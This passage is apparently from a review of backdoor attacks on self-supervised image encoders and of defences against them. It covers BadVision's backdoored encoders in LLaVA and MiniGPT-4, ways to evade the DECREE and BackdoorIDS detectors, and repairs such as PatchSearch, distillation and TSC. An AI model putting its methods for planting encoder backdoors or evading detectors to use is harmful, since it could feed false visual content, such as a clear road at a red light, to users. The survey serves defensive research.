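FAB on CLIP is the clearest case of clean training overwriting a backdoor, with the attack success rate falling from almost 100% to chance. The new attack's advantage is smaller elsewhere. On house-number digits with ResNet-18, the new attack scored 54.1%, against 53.8% for Hibernated Backdoor and 52.3% for FAB, which is a tie given the variation between runs. The comparison did not include BadEncoder or DRUPE, so it does not show how they would perform.

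The main comparison also lacks a clean encoder fine-tuned in the same way. The attacker tunes the noise on clean copies, so some of it might fool any model trained for the task. However, success fell to 0% when the user's data included correctly labelled clean versions of all the pictures the attacker had poisoned, which suggests that the edited weights matter.

The attack also worked on DINOv2, a more modern encoder. The attacker backdoored it using one collection of aerial photographs, and the user fine-tuned it on another. The fine-tuned model then classified 39.7% of pictures from other classes as the target class, "parking lot", when they contained the trigger, compared with at most 5.3% for the older attacks.

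A larger change in image style almost stopped the backdoor from working. Classifiers fine-tuned on house numbers misclassified 45.2% of triggered images of other digits as the target digit, but only 1.1% when the images showed handwritten digits from MNIST. Both tests used the same weights, so further training cannot explain the drop. When the user also fine-tuned on MNIST, the rate was 0.04%.

Another experiment reduced the attacker's dataset from 73,000 pictures to 3,000, while the user fine-tuned on about 600,000 house-number pictures. The attack's success rate stayed between 52% and 58%. This backdoor can therefore survive fine-tuning on a large clean dataset, and the attacker needs little data to plant it. But the user's dataset stayed the same size, so the experiment does not show whether a larger one would erase more of the backdoor.

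Some users choose LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. In one run on images of house numbers, LoRA trained 2.54% of the parameters, and the Poison-then-Hide attack succeeded 55.0% of the time, about the same as after full fine-tuning. An ordinary backdoor might behave differently, because Poison-then-Hide needs some fine-tuning to become active.

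### When the encoder feeds a language model

A vision-language model usually has three parts: an image encoder, a small projection layer that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can read, and the language model itself. The open models LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 use encoders from the CLIP and EVA families. Their developers kept the encoders frozen while training the other parts, so this training could not overwrite a backdoor in them.

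Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, exploited this with an attack called BadVision. The attacker edits a released encoder without knowing which language model it will be connected to or which tasks it will be used for. The attack requires 5,000 shadow images and one target image, such as a photograph of a cat on a rug. The edited encoder should then produce almost the same output for any picture with the trigger as it does for the target image.

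This is a stricter goal than getting a picture classified correctly. A classifier only needs the embedding to fall on the correct side of a boundary, whereas a language model may describe colours, backgrounds and small objects. The language model also receives a much longer encoder output than the usual embedding, sometimes more than 40,000 numbers. DRUPE's method of spreading the embeddings of triggered pictures over a wide region would therefore make the description the attacker wants less precise.

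BadVision first adjusts faint noise, again limited to 8 out of 255, so that adding it to a picture moves the clean encoder's output towards its output for the target image. This noise is the trigger. The attacker then keeps it fixed and trains the encoder with two losses like BadEncoder's, one that pulls the outputs for triggered pictures towards the target's and one that keeps the outputs for clean pictures close to the original. A third loss makes the encoder respond only to the exact trigger.

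For the third loss, the training program repeatedly searches for a decoy: some other noise δ* that makes different pictures' embeddings alike. A penalty keeps the decoy from resembling the real trigger. The edited encoder f′ then learns to treat pictures with the decoy as the clean encoder f does:

$$L_{\text{focus}} = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} s\big(f'(x+\delta^*),\; f(x+\delta^*)\big)$$

D is the shadow dataset and s is cosine similarity. This loss targets DECREE. During training, the attacker runs a search similar to DECREE's and removes what it finds.

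### What the language model says, and how often

When the target image was the Mona Lisa, LLaVA described a triggered photograph of a bus as a painting of a smiling woman in a museum. In another test, a user asked whether to keep driving at a junction. With a clean encoder, the model answered that the driver should slow down for the red light. With the backdoored encoder and the trigger added to the image, it answered that the road was clear and the driver could keep going. The language model composed both false responses from the false visual input, without any text written by the attacker.

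Liu and Zhang counted an attack as successful when the caption mentioned the target's main subject. They tested pictures from five datasets:

| Attack | LLaVA with CLIP | MiniGPT-4 with EVA |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial noise on an unedited encoder | 10–53% | 0–3% |
| BadEncoder | 0–4% | 99–100% |
| BadVision | 100% | 98–99% |

The first row is a baseline. Noise alone succeeded about a quarter of the time on CLIP, so the edited weights account for most, but perhaps not all, of BadVision's effect.

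BadEncoder failed on CLIP because it broke the encoder. After the attack, LLaVA's captioning score on clean COCO images fell from 91.2 to 3.5, which any user would notice. With BadVision, the score fell to 86.6, and the average drop across eight benchmarks was 1.4 points.

The paper reports an average relative loss of 77.6% for LLaVA on triggered pictures. Its detailed scores imply a larger loss, about 86% if the eight benchmarks are weighted equally. For MiniGPT-4, they imply a loss of about 45%. Captioning scores fell the most. On two question-answering benchmarks, LLaVA still answered about 35% of questions correctly, partly because over a third had yes-or-no answers that it could guess.

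The same encoder also worked in a larger version of LLaVA, with 13 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. The attacker did no further training, and the attack again succeeded 100% of the time.

DECREE missed both BadVision encoders. It flags an encoder when the pattern it finds covers less than 10% of the picture, but the pattern for CLIP covered 22.0%, close to the clean encoder's 22.3%. The evidence for why BadVision evades DECREE is mixed. Without the third loss, the pattern covered 5.1%, so DECREE would have caught the encoder. But in a version without the optimised trigger, adding the third loss made detection easier, shrinking the pattern from 18.1% to 7.2%.

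Liu and Zhang also fine-tuned the CLIP encoder on 30,000 clean pictures for three passes. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to an average of 94.2%, and similarity to the target image fell from 0.85 to 0.79. A developer who trains the encoder for much longer while building a vision-language model might overwrite more of the backdoor. Ordinary handling of image files may hinder the attacker more, since Liu and Zhang acknowledge that transformations applied as pictures spread online can destroy the trigger.

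### Clustering without labels

Some users sort unlabelled pictures into groups instead of training a classifier. In deep contrastive clustering, one training run produces both the encoder and the groups. One loss matches two views of each picture, as in SimCLR, and another trains the model to put both views in the same group.

Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) poisoned the training pictures for this process in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*. They gave each class its own small patch during training, then added a patch from a different class at test time. In their explanation, the first loss teaches the encoder to recognise the patch, and the second ties the patch to a group.

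Clustering accuracy is the share of pictures placed in the right group, after each group is matched to a true class. The labels are used only for scoring. The table shows results with 10% of the training pictures poisoned.

| Dataset | Clean model, triggered pictures | Poisoned model, clean pictures | Poisoned model, triggered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 (10 classes) | 89.0% | 88.4% | 73.3% |
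| ImageNet-Dogs (15 breeds) | 36.5% | 25.1% | 10.1% |
| STL10 (10 classes) | 74.5% | 76.5% | 10.4% |

The first column shows that the patches alone do little harm, so the poisoned training causes the damage. At a poisoning rate of 5%, accuracy on triggered pictures had already fallen to 9.3% on STL10, but only to 86.8% on ImageNet-10. The attack also worked on three other clustering methods, with accuracy on triggered ImageNet-10 pictures between 28.8% and 70.9%.

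These figures measure disruption and do not show whether the attacker can choose the group. A second measure ignores the names of the groups and scores how well they separate the classes. On STL10, it was still 43.6 out of 100 for triggered pictures, against 68.5 for clean ones, so many pictures of the same class stayed together while moving to the wrong group. That would fit a controlled backdoor, but a direct count of pictures reaching the patch's own group would be better evidence.

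The poisoning rates, from 5% to 20%, are also much higher than in most attacks on encoders. Zhou and colleagues used the true classes to assign the patches, although they assume an attacker without labels. An attacker might instead use contrastive selection to find groups of similar pictures, but this would need testing.

Here, no later training stage can overwrite the link unless the user adds one. Zhou and colleagues added one by training the poisoned model to imitate a clean model on clean pictures, which raised accuracy on triggered ImageNet-10 pictures from 73.3% to 85.8%. However, a user who already had the clean model could use it instead of the poisoned one.

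### Object detection and segmentation

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and names its class. In *SSL-OTA*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2024) built detectors on a MoCo encoder and fine-tuned all layers. They wanted the detectors to label any person with a patch on them as a "dog".

In the simpler attack, the attacker poisons 0.5% of the user's detection data and falsifies the labels. In the stronger one, the attacker also supplies a backdoored encoder. On VOC2007, a detection benchmark, the backdoored encoder raised the attack's success rate from 72.6% to 86.6%. On the larger and more complex COCO dataset, it made almost no difference (70.0% and 70.3%).

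Wang and colleagues suggest that COCO's many small objects and varied images reduce the encoder's contribution. Fine-tuning on COCO may also have overwritten the encoder's backdoor while the poisoned labels taught the detector a new one. Every test of the backdoored encoder also included poisoned detection data, so the experiments cannot separate these explanations or show whether a backdoor in the encoder alone can survive detector training.

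There is even less evidence on segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, says that classification is the most studied task and that segmentation poses separate problems because each pixel's class depends on its surroundings. An attack like BadEncoder controls one embedding for the whole picture, while a segmentation model uses a grid of local features. BadVision's control over an encoder's longer output suggests that an attacker might manipulate such a grid, but captioning results don't show whether the attack would change pixel labels.

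### Which step could overwrite the link

| Use of the encoder | Step that could overwrite the link | Does it? |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | training on the user's labelled pictures | partly for DRUPE (97% to 49%), completely for FAB on CLIP |
| LoRA | training the added matrices | unknown for ordinary backdoors; one attack designed for fine-tuning reached 55% |
| LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 | none, because the encoder stays frozen | no; success was 98–100% |
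| CLIP after brief fine-tuning, for LLaVA | three passes over 30,000 clean pictures | only slightly (100% to 94%) |
| Contrastive clustering | none after the poisoned training | no, unless the user adds a repair step |
| Object detection | training the whole detector | unknown, because the user's data also contained triggers |

DRUPE's 49% and BadVision's 94% come from different tests, so they don't prove that BadVision is more durable. DRUPE's user trained a small encoder for a new classification task, whereas the BadVision test briefly adjusted a much larger one. BadVision's trigger also moved pictures towards the target before the encoder was edited, which, as with TransTroj, may help it survive later changes to the weights.

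## Finding poisoned images and repairing encoders

The available defences depend on what the defender has access to. Someone who trains an encoder can search the training images for poisoned ones or change the training procedure. Someone who downloads an encoder usually can't see those images, but may have enough clean images of their own to retrain it. A user without clean images can still inspect each incoming image for signs of a trigger.

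### How PatchSearch finds poisoned images

PatchSearch is a defence for trainers, designed by Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*. It needs no labels and no trusted data. The trainer first trains an encoder on the whole suspect dataset, backdoor included, and then uses that encoder to find the images responsible:

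1. K-means sorts the embeddings of all the training images into 1,000 clusters. Images with the same trigger tend to have similar embeddings, so many of them should share a cluster.
2. For a given image, a method called Grad-CAM highlights the region that does most to place the image in its cluster. The program cuts out the 60×60 square with the highest values.
3. The program pastes this square onto 1,000 other images and counts how many of them move to the cluster that the square came from. This count is the image's poison score. The 1,000 test images lie near the centres of their own clusters, so an ordinary patch should rarely move them.
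4. The program scores two random images from each cluster, drops the quarter of the clusters with the lowest scores, and repeats until no clusters remain. A cluster's score is the highest score of any image in it.
5. The trainer takes the 20 highest-scoring patches, pastes them onto training images, and trains a small classifier to tell these from unaltered images. The trainer then removes every training image that the classifier flags and trains a new encoder on the rest.

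The fourth step avoids scoring most of the images. The first round scores 2,000 images and each later round scores a quarter fewer than the one before, so the total is about 2,000 × (1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + …) = 8,000 images, or 6% of ImageNet-100.

The classifier is needed because poison scores alone are not precise enough. When Tejankar and colleagues ranked every image by score, catching nearly all the poisoned images sometimes meant discarding many clean ones too. However, some of the "unaltered" examples used to train the classifier are poisoned images that the search has not yet found. To reduce the effect of these mislabeled examples, the researchers left out the highest-scoring tenth of the images, stopped training early and averaged five classifiers.

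### Results against the patch attack

Tejankar and colleagues tested PatchSearch on ImageNet-100 with the ten classes and triggers from Saha and colleagues' patch attack. They used MoCo v3, a later version of MoCo, with a vision transformer.

| Encoder used for the search | Poisoning rate | Poisoned images caught | Images removed | Share of removed images that were poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
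| BYOL, ResNet-18 | 0.5% | 98.0% | 1,115 | 58.8% |
| MoCo v3, transformer | 0.5% | 98.8% | 1,567 | 48.3% |
| MoCo v3, transformer | 1% | 99.0% | 2,368 | 59.5% |

Catching 98% of 650 poisoned images leaves about 13. These should be harmless, because 65 poisoned images had almost no effect in Saha and colleagues' experiments with MoCo v2. The attack success rates for the retrained encoders, shown in the next table, support this. The table also includes i-CutMix, a change to the training recipe, for comparison.

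| Training method | Poisoning rate | Clean encoder | No defence | i-CutMix | PatchSearch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3, transformer | 0.5% | 0.5% | 34.5% | 4.9% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| MoCo v3, transformer | 1% | 0.5% | 51.2% | 8.8% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| MoCo v2, ResNet-18 | 0.5% | 0.7% | 14.2% | 2.5% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| BYOL, ResNet-18 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 42.0% | 7.4% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

With PatchSearch alone, accuracy on clean images stayed within 0.7 percentage points of the clean encoder's. The patch attack worked better in these experiments than in Saha and colleagues' original runs.

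For the result in the MoCo v2 row, Tejankar and colleagues searched for poisoned images with the MoCo v3 transformer, because the backdoor in the MoCo v2 encoder was too weak for PatchSearch to detect. They then trained the MoCo v2 encoder on the cleaned data. To find poisoned images, a trainer may therefore have to train an extra encoder, chosen because it is easy to attack.

PatchSearch also worked when the attacker pasted five patches on each poisoned image instead of one, reducing false positives from 1,997 to 42. In another test, the attacker added 700 poisoned food photographs to ImageNet-100, and the user's task was to classify the 101 kinds of food in Food101. With a BYOL encoder, the patch caused the classifier to assign 3,127 of the 5,000 test images from other classes to the target class, and PatchSearch reduced this number to 32.

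### What the search costs on a clean dataset

A trainer doesn't know in advance whether a dataset contains poison. When Tejankar and colleagues ran PatchSearch on a clean copy of ImageNet-100, it discarded about 6,000 images, or 5% of the training set. Accuracy on patched test images fell from 64.6% to 63.2%.

That is more than it removed from any of the poisoned datasets in the table above, probably because, when no trigger exists, the 20 highest-scoring patches show ordinary objects and the classifier flags every picture that contains something similar. The trainer can check for this by looking at the 20 patches. In the poisoned datasets, at least 96% of the top 20 images were poisoned.

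The trainer also has to guess the size of the trigger. PatchSearch worked best when the square it cut out was close to the trigger's true size of 50×50. Tejankar and colleagues suggest trying several sizes and comparing the poison scores. At a wrong size most images score about the same, while at the right size a few score far above the rest. In their tests, the size whose scores had the largest standard deviation relative to their mean also gave the best detection.

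### Triggers that PatchSearch misses

PatchSearch assumes that the trigger is a patch smaller than the objects in the image. CTRL's waves break this assumption because they cover the whole image. The search also works better when poisoned images fall in the same cluster, which is less likely with composite images.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on two versions of CorruptEncoder, one with the usual patch and one with a large, faint pattern blended into the area beside the object. Both versions used 650 poisoned images.

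| Attack | Success rate before the defence | Poisoned images caught |
|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 14.3% | 83.7% |
| CorruptEncoder, patch | 89.9% | 37.1% |
| CorruptEncoder, blended pattern | 71.7% | 2.7% |

The researchers explain that CorruptEncoder's unrelated backgrounds give the patches PatchSearch cuts out varied features. With the patch trigger, about 400 poisoned images would remain in the training set after filtering. The researchers did not retrain an encoder on the remaining images, but Noisy Alignment, another composite attack, still worked after a similar partial removal. The blended trigger lowered the attack's success rate by 18 percentage points but hid almost every poisoned image.

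### Mixing pictures during training

A trainer can also make the backdoor harder to learn without finding any poisoned images. i-CutMix pastes a random piece of one training picture into another and trains the encoder to match the result with both sources, weighting each match by that source's share of the area. If the pasted piece covers 30% of the picture, the original picture gets a weight of 0.7 and the other picture gets 0.3.

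The method already existed as a way to train better encoders, and Tejankar and colleagues adopted it as a defence. It raised the clean encoder's accuracy from 70.5% to 75.6% with MoCo v3 and made almost no difference with BYOL, so a trainer loses no accuracy by using it, at least on ImageNet-100. But it leaves part of the backdoor in place, as the table of success rates shows, and it doesn't identify the poisoned images.

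To find out which part of i-CutMix weakens the attack, they changed one thing at a time, with "Rottweiler" as the target class:

| Training recipe | Accuracy on clean images | False positives on patched images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MoCo v3 | 70.5% | 1,412 |
| i-CutMix | 75.6% | 268 |
| Pasted pieces, without the proportional weights | 71.4% | 104 |
| Black boxes instead of pieces of pictures | 71.5% | 1,333 |
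| Random noise instead of pieces of pictures | 70.5% | 1,480 |

Covering part of the picture with black boxes or noise barely affected the backdoor, so the pasted piece has to show real content. Tejankar and colleagues think pasting in real content forces the encoder to use the whole picture instead of relying on one small area. They checked the idea on clean encoders by measuring how strongly patches of ordinary pictures could pull other images into their own cluster. i-CutMix reduced the total pull by 71% for BYOL and 45% for MoCo v3.

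All these tests used a visible patch. If i-CutMix works by discouraging reliance on small areas, it may be less effective against CTRL or BLTO, whose triggers cover the whole image.

Another option is to train a masked autoencoder, which resisted the patch attack in Saha and colleagues' experiments. Tejankar and colleagues compared an undefended masked autoencoder with a MoCo v3 encoder protected by PatchSearch and i-CutMix, fine-tuning both on labelled images. The masked autoencoder showed no advantage in this comparison. With 1% of the labels, it reached 65.7% accuracy with 98 false positives, while the protected MoCo v3 reached 78.2% with 17. With 10% of the labels, accuracy was nearly equal (84.0% and 84.9%), but the masked autoencoder still had more false positives (40 against 11).

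### Distilling a suspect encoder into a new one

A user who has only the finished encoder can train a new one to imitate it on clean images. Saha and colleagues did this with CompRess, a distillation method for encoders trained without labels. CompRess compares each clean picture x with a set of randomly chosen anchor images a₁, a₂, …, and turns the similarities into probabilities:

$$p_T(i) \propto \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(f_T(x), f_T(a_i))/\tau\big), \qquad p_S(i) \propto \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(f_S(x), f_T(a_i))/\tau\big)$$

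Here f_T is the suspect encoder (the teacher), f_S is the new one (the student), and τ is a temperature as in SimCLR's loss. Training makes p_S match p_T, so the student learns the teacher's similarities between clean pictures. Because no clean picture contains the trigger, the student isn't trained to copy the teacher's response to it.

The test used MoCo v2 encoders trained on ImageNet-100. Every image of the target class was patched, which gave a poisoning rate of 1%. The figures are averages over ten target classes.

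| Encoder | Accuracy on clean images | False positives on patched images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned teacher | 50.1% | 1,683 | 34.0% |
| Student, 25% of the data (about 32,000 images) | 44.6% | 38 | 0.8% |
| Student, 10% (about 12,700) | 38.3% | 45 | 0.9% |
| Student, 5% (about 6,300) | 32.1% | 54 | 1.1% |

Even the smallest clean dataset almost eliminated the backdoor. But using fewer images reduced accuracy, by 5.5 percentage points with 25% of the data and by 18 points with 5%.

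Tejankar and colleagues measured 49.4% accuracy and 50 false positives when they used PatchSearch against the same attack. PatchSearch left about as few false positives as distillation with 5% of the data, and it hardly reduced accuracy. But it needs the poisoned training set, which someone who downloads an encoder rarely has.

Distillation also worked against CorruptEncoder in a test by Zhang and colleagues, where the user's task was to classify images from a different set of 100 ImageNet classes. Localized cropping, which takes both training views from nearly the same place, is included for comparison.

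| Defence | Accuracy, CorruptEncoder | Success rate, CorruptEncoder | Accuracy, CorruptEncoder+ | Success rate, CorruptEncoder+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 89.9% | 61.7% | 97.8% |
| CompRess, 5% clean data | 49.4% | 1.1% | 49.9% | 0.9% |
| CompRess, 20% clean data | 58.7% | 1.0% | 58.6% | 1.1% |
| Localized cropping | 56.3% | 0.9% | 56.1% | 0.8% |

The remaining 1% probably does not come from the backdoor, because distilling a clean encoder gave 0.9%. With 20% clean data, accuracy falls by about three percentage points, less than with localized cropping. With 5%, it falls by about 12 points.

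Distillation removes backdoors more thoroughly than fine-tuning, which starts from the suspect encoder's backdoored weights. When Tejankar and colleagues fine-tuned a whole poisoned MoCo v3 encoder on clean labelled images, the attack caused 686 false positives, compared with 1,709 with a linear probe. Its success rate after fine-tuning was about 14%, so the backdoor, like DRUPE's, was weakened but still usable.

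An attacker could defeat distillation by getting triggered images into the user's "clean" set, which is a real risk if the user collects that set from the same websites as the original training data. Distillation also cannot remove a weakness that clean encoders share, such as the one BLTO's learned trigger exploits on CIFAR-10. Both sets of results above come from attacks with visible patches, so they don't show how well distillation would handle CTRL, INACTIVE or DRUPE.

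### Repairing the weights with a few clean images

Two newer methods try to repair the encoder itself with only 5% of its training data. Unlearning trains a model to stop responding to a backdoor pattern, and SSL-Cleanse (2024) adapts it to encoders trained without labels. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC), which is based on the fact that the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. TSC doesn't look for a backdoor pattern.

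If two neurons in a layer trade places, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, the network still computes exactly the same function. For layer weights W_l and reorderings P_l, the new weights are

$$W_l' = P_l\, W_l\, P_{l-1}^{\top}$$

TSC makes a copy of the suspect encoder and reorders its neurons so that they match the original's as poorly as possible. The copy still has the backdoor. The defender then connects the two sets of weights, θ_A and θ_B, by a curve:

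$$\gamma(t) = (1-t)^2\,\theta_A + 2t(1-t)\,\theta_M + t^2\,\theta_B$$

The defender keeps the endpoints fixed and trains only the middle weights θ_M, using clean images and the encoder's original training method, so that encoders all along the curve work well on clean images. For self-supervised encoders, Peng and colleagues pick the point t = 0.25, where the weights are a weighted average of the original (56%), θ_M (38%) and the copy (6%).

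A layer with two neurons shows why this could remove a backdoor. Suppose one neuron responds to fur and the other to the trigger, and they have swapped positions in the copy. Averaging the two encoders gives two neurons that each respond partly to fur and partly to the trigger. Training on clean images restores the response to fur because that lowers the training loss, but restoring the response to the trigger would not lower it.

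The mixing also harms ordinary features. In the second stage, the defender again reorders the new encoder's neurons to match the original's, connects the two encoders with another curve, and picks a point on that curve. For self-supervised encoders, Peng and colleagues run both stages twice.

The theorem shows that reordering the neurons raises an upper bound on the loss for poisoned images. The loss itself could stay low, so this does not prove that TSC raises it, although they describe their theory that way. The bound for clean images also rises, which is why the second stage is necessary. The evidence for TSC is therefore mainly experimental.

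### How SSL-Cleanse and TSC compare

Peng and colleagues tested both methods on SimCLR encoders attacked with BadEncoder or CTRL. They also tested an older method, mode connectivity repair (MCR), which draws a curve between the suspect encoder and a slightly fine-tuned version of it without reordering anything. The table shows their results averaged over six encoder-task combinations for BadEncoder and eight for CTRL.

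| Defence | Accuracy, BadEncoder | Success rate, BadEncoder | Accuracy, CTRL | Success rate, CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 99.2% | 66.4% | 55.3% |
| MCR | 73.6% | 18.4% | 63.8% | 33.2% |
| SSL-Cleanse | 71.9% | 3.9% | 63.2% | 3.4% |
| TSC | 72.6% | 4.9% | 64.0% | 3.1% |

SSL-Cleanse and TSC did about equally well. The highest attack success rate after TSC was 10.3%, for BadEncoder on house numbers, and the highest after SSL-Cleanse was 10.0%, for CTRL on the same task. MCR's results varied widely around its average. With CIFAR-10 encoders, it reduced BadEncoder's success rate to 0.5% on traffic signs but left it at 65.6% on house numbers.

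CTRL is an important addition because PatchSearch cannot handle its trigger. However, the exact strength of the attack is unclear, because the poisoning rate is 5% in the results but 0.5% in the description of the experiment.

Peng and colleagues also designed an attack against TSC. The attacker trains a curve of backdoored encoders, from the released encoder to a reordered copy, hoping TSC will pick a point where the backdoor still works. TSC reduced this attack's success rate to between 1.9% and 6.1%. The researchers suggest that TSC finds a different reordering from the attacker's, since many are possible, and that training on clean images moves its curve away from the backdoor.

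They did not test DRUPE. TSC relies on training with clean images to preserve ordinary features but not the trigger's. An attacker could try to defeat TSC by making the trigger depend on features that the encoder also needs for clean images.

Defences designed for supervised classifiers work poorly on self-supervised encoders. Peng and colleagues applied two of them, I-BAU and SAU, to a CIFAR-10 encoder together with its STL10 classifier. Clean accuracy fell from 76.7% to 30.1% with I-BAU and 21.5% with SAU.

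### The accuracy lost in a repair

A cautious user would also repair encoders that turn out to be clean. On six combinations of clean encoder and task, TSC reduced accuracy by an average of 5.0 percentage points and SSL-Cleanse by 5.6. Most of the accuracy loss from repair therefore occurs whether or not the encoder has a backdoor.

The cost can be much higher for CLIP, whose training data OpenAI has not released. Peng and colleagues attacked CLIP with BadEncoder and repaired it with the roughly 120,000 captioned pictures in MS-COCO. These are the zero-shot results:

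| User's task | Clean accuracy, before → after TSC | Attack success rate, before → after TSC |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC 2007 | 71.2% → 75.1% | 99.9% → 1.5% |
| STL10 | 94.1% → 90.3% | 99.9% → 0.9% |
| Food101 | 67.7% → 61.7% | 100.0% → 0.3% |
| GTSRB | 29.9% → 17.2% | 99.4% → 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.0% → 41.6% | 99.4% → 1.3% |

The paper's main text reports results for only the first three tasks, and the two largest losses appear in an appendix. Peng and colleagues explain that VOC's images resemble those in MS-COCO, while CIFAR-10's and GTSRB's do not, so the encoder may have lost features needed for those two datasets. A user who repairs a general-purpose encoder this way should check its accuracy on every task it will be used for.

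MCR did not work on CLIP, leaving attack success rates at 99% or more in the zero-shot tests. Peng and colleagues did not try SSL-Cleanse on CLIP because its unlearning step depends on SimCLR's training method.

Peng and colleagues' CLIP experiments also suggest that a linear probe may not protect users from BadEncoder. Before any repair, the attack succeeded 99.3% of the time with a linear probe on STL10 and 97.9% of the time on Food101, to which they had added pictures of trucks, the target class. *BadCLIP++* reports a success rate of only 1.4% for BadEncoder against a linear probe.

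### BackdoorIDS: covering a picture piece by piece

A user with no clean images can still examine each image before classifying it. *BackdoorIDS* checks for a sudden change in the embedding when masking disables a trigger.

The detector divides a picture into a 16×16 grid and covers the 256 squares one after another in random order. It computes an embedding at each step but uses only the first three quarters of the sequence, because the embedding changes abruptly when even more squares are covered, whether or not the picture has a trigger. It multiplies the average cosine distance d between the first five embeddings by a constant s to get a radius. The DBSCAN algorithm then groups the embeddings by linking those within this radius of one another. The detector classifies the picture as clean if there is one group and as having a trigger if there are more.

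Suppose s is 5, the value for small encoders. In a clean picture, the first five embeddings might lie 0.02 apart on average, which gives a radius of 0.1. If the embedding keeps changing in steps of about 0.02, DBSCAN links the whole sequence into one group. In a triggered picture, the first five embeddings might lie only 0.001 apart, because the trigger almost entirely determines them, so the radius is 0.005. When the trigger fails and the embedding jumps by 0.3, DBSCAN cannot link the embeddings before the jump to those after it.

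The researchers tested BackdoorIDS on weight-editing attacks, including DRUPE. For the post-defence figures, they counted a clean image as a classification error if the detector flagged it.

| Attack | Triggered images caught | Clean images flagged | Attack success rate, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 95.8% | 17.4% | 99.5% → 4.5% | 79.1% → 65.7% |
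| DRUPE | 82.8% | 19.2% | 83.1% → 7.6% | 75.0% → 56.0% |
| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 28.4% | 99.6% → 6.9% | 57.5% → 42.5% |
| BadCLIP, transformer | 95.8% | 25.8% | 100.0% → 4.1% | 61.4% → 46.9% |
| BadVision, LLaVA-1.5 | 97.0% | 23.8% | 99.0% → 3.0% | 85.3 → 68.7 (caption score) |

BackdoorIDS caught 83% of DRUPE's triggered images, even though DRUPE evaded both DECREE and Beatrix. DRUPE avoids detection by spreading triggered images among clean ones, but BackdoorIDS looks only at how a single image's embedding changes and doesn't compare images with each other. Only 49% of the images it missed activated the backdoor, so many of them were harmless.

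BadVision's trigger is faint noise over the whole picture, so the method is not limited to patches. The main experiments do not include CTRL.

### False alarms and other limits of BackdoorIDS

BackdoorIDS flags about a fifth of clean images, so most of its alarms are false unless attacks are very common. In the experiments, 5% of the images had a trigger. Out of 1,000 images in the BadEncoder test, the detector would catch about 48 of the 50 triggered ones and flag 165 clean ones. If one image in 10,000 had a trigger, there would be about 1,800 false alarms for every correct one.

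This also causes the loss of accuracy in the table. The table may overstate the loss for DRUPE, because the paper's counts of flagged and accepted images imply a clean accuracy of about 64% after filtering, not 56%. When the researchers increased s or used more than the first five embeddings to set the radius, false alarms dropped sharply and detection fell only slightly. But the user has to choose these settings without knowing what attack to expect. The researchers used s = 5 for small encoders and s = 50 for CLIP and LLaVA.

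Two other detectors flagged clean images about as often and caught fewer triggered ones. DeDe, the reconstruction-based detector, caught 89% of triggered images for BadEncoder, 70% for DRUPE and 7% for BadVision. PatchProcessing, which removes or shuffles parts of an image and checks whether its predicted class changes, caught 84%, 75% and 41%, respectively.

A user could also try to clean every image instead of rejecting some. ZIP and SampDetox do this with generative image models, but they also reduced accuracy. On the BadCLIP transformer, clean accuracy fell to 47.5% with ZIP and 49.3% with SampDetox, little better than with BackdoorIDS, and the attack still succeeded 55% and 47% of the time, respectively.

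BackdoorIDS takes about 0.03 seconds per picture on a small encoder and 0.2 seconds on CLIP, using one RTX 4090 graphics card. With LLaVA it takes 3.2 seconds, about a third of the 9.9 seconds the model takes to answer. Heavy compression can defeat the detector: it stopped recognising triggered pictures for the BadCLIP transformer when the researchers saved them as JPEGs with a quality setting below 40.

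An attacker could also target the way the detector sets its radius, which assumes that a triggered picture's embedding hardly moves while the first few squares are covered. FIDA, the attack on face encoders, trains triggered embeddings to change sharply when someone adds noise. If an attacker trained them to change sharply when small areas are covered, the first five embeddings would lie far apart and the radius would be large. DBSCAN might then link the whole sequence into one group, and the detector would accept the picture as clean.
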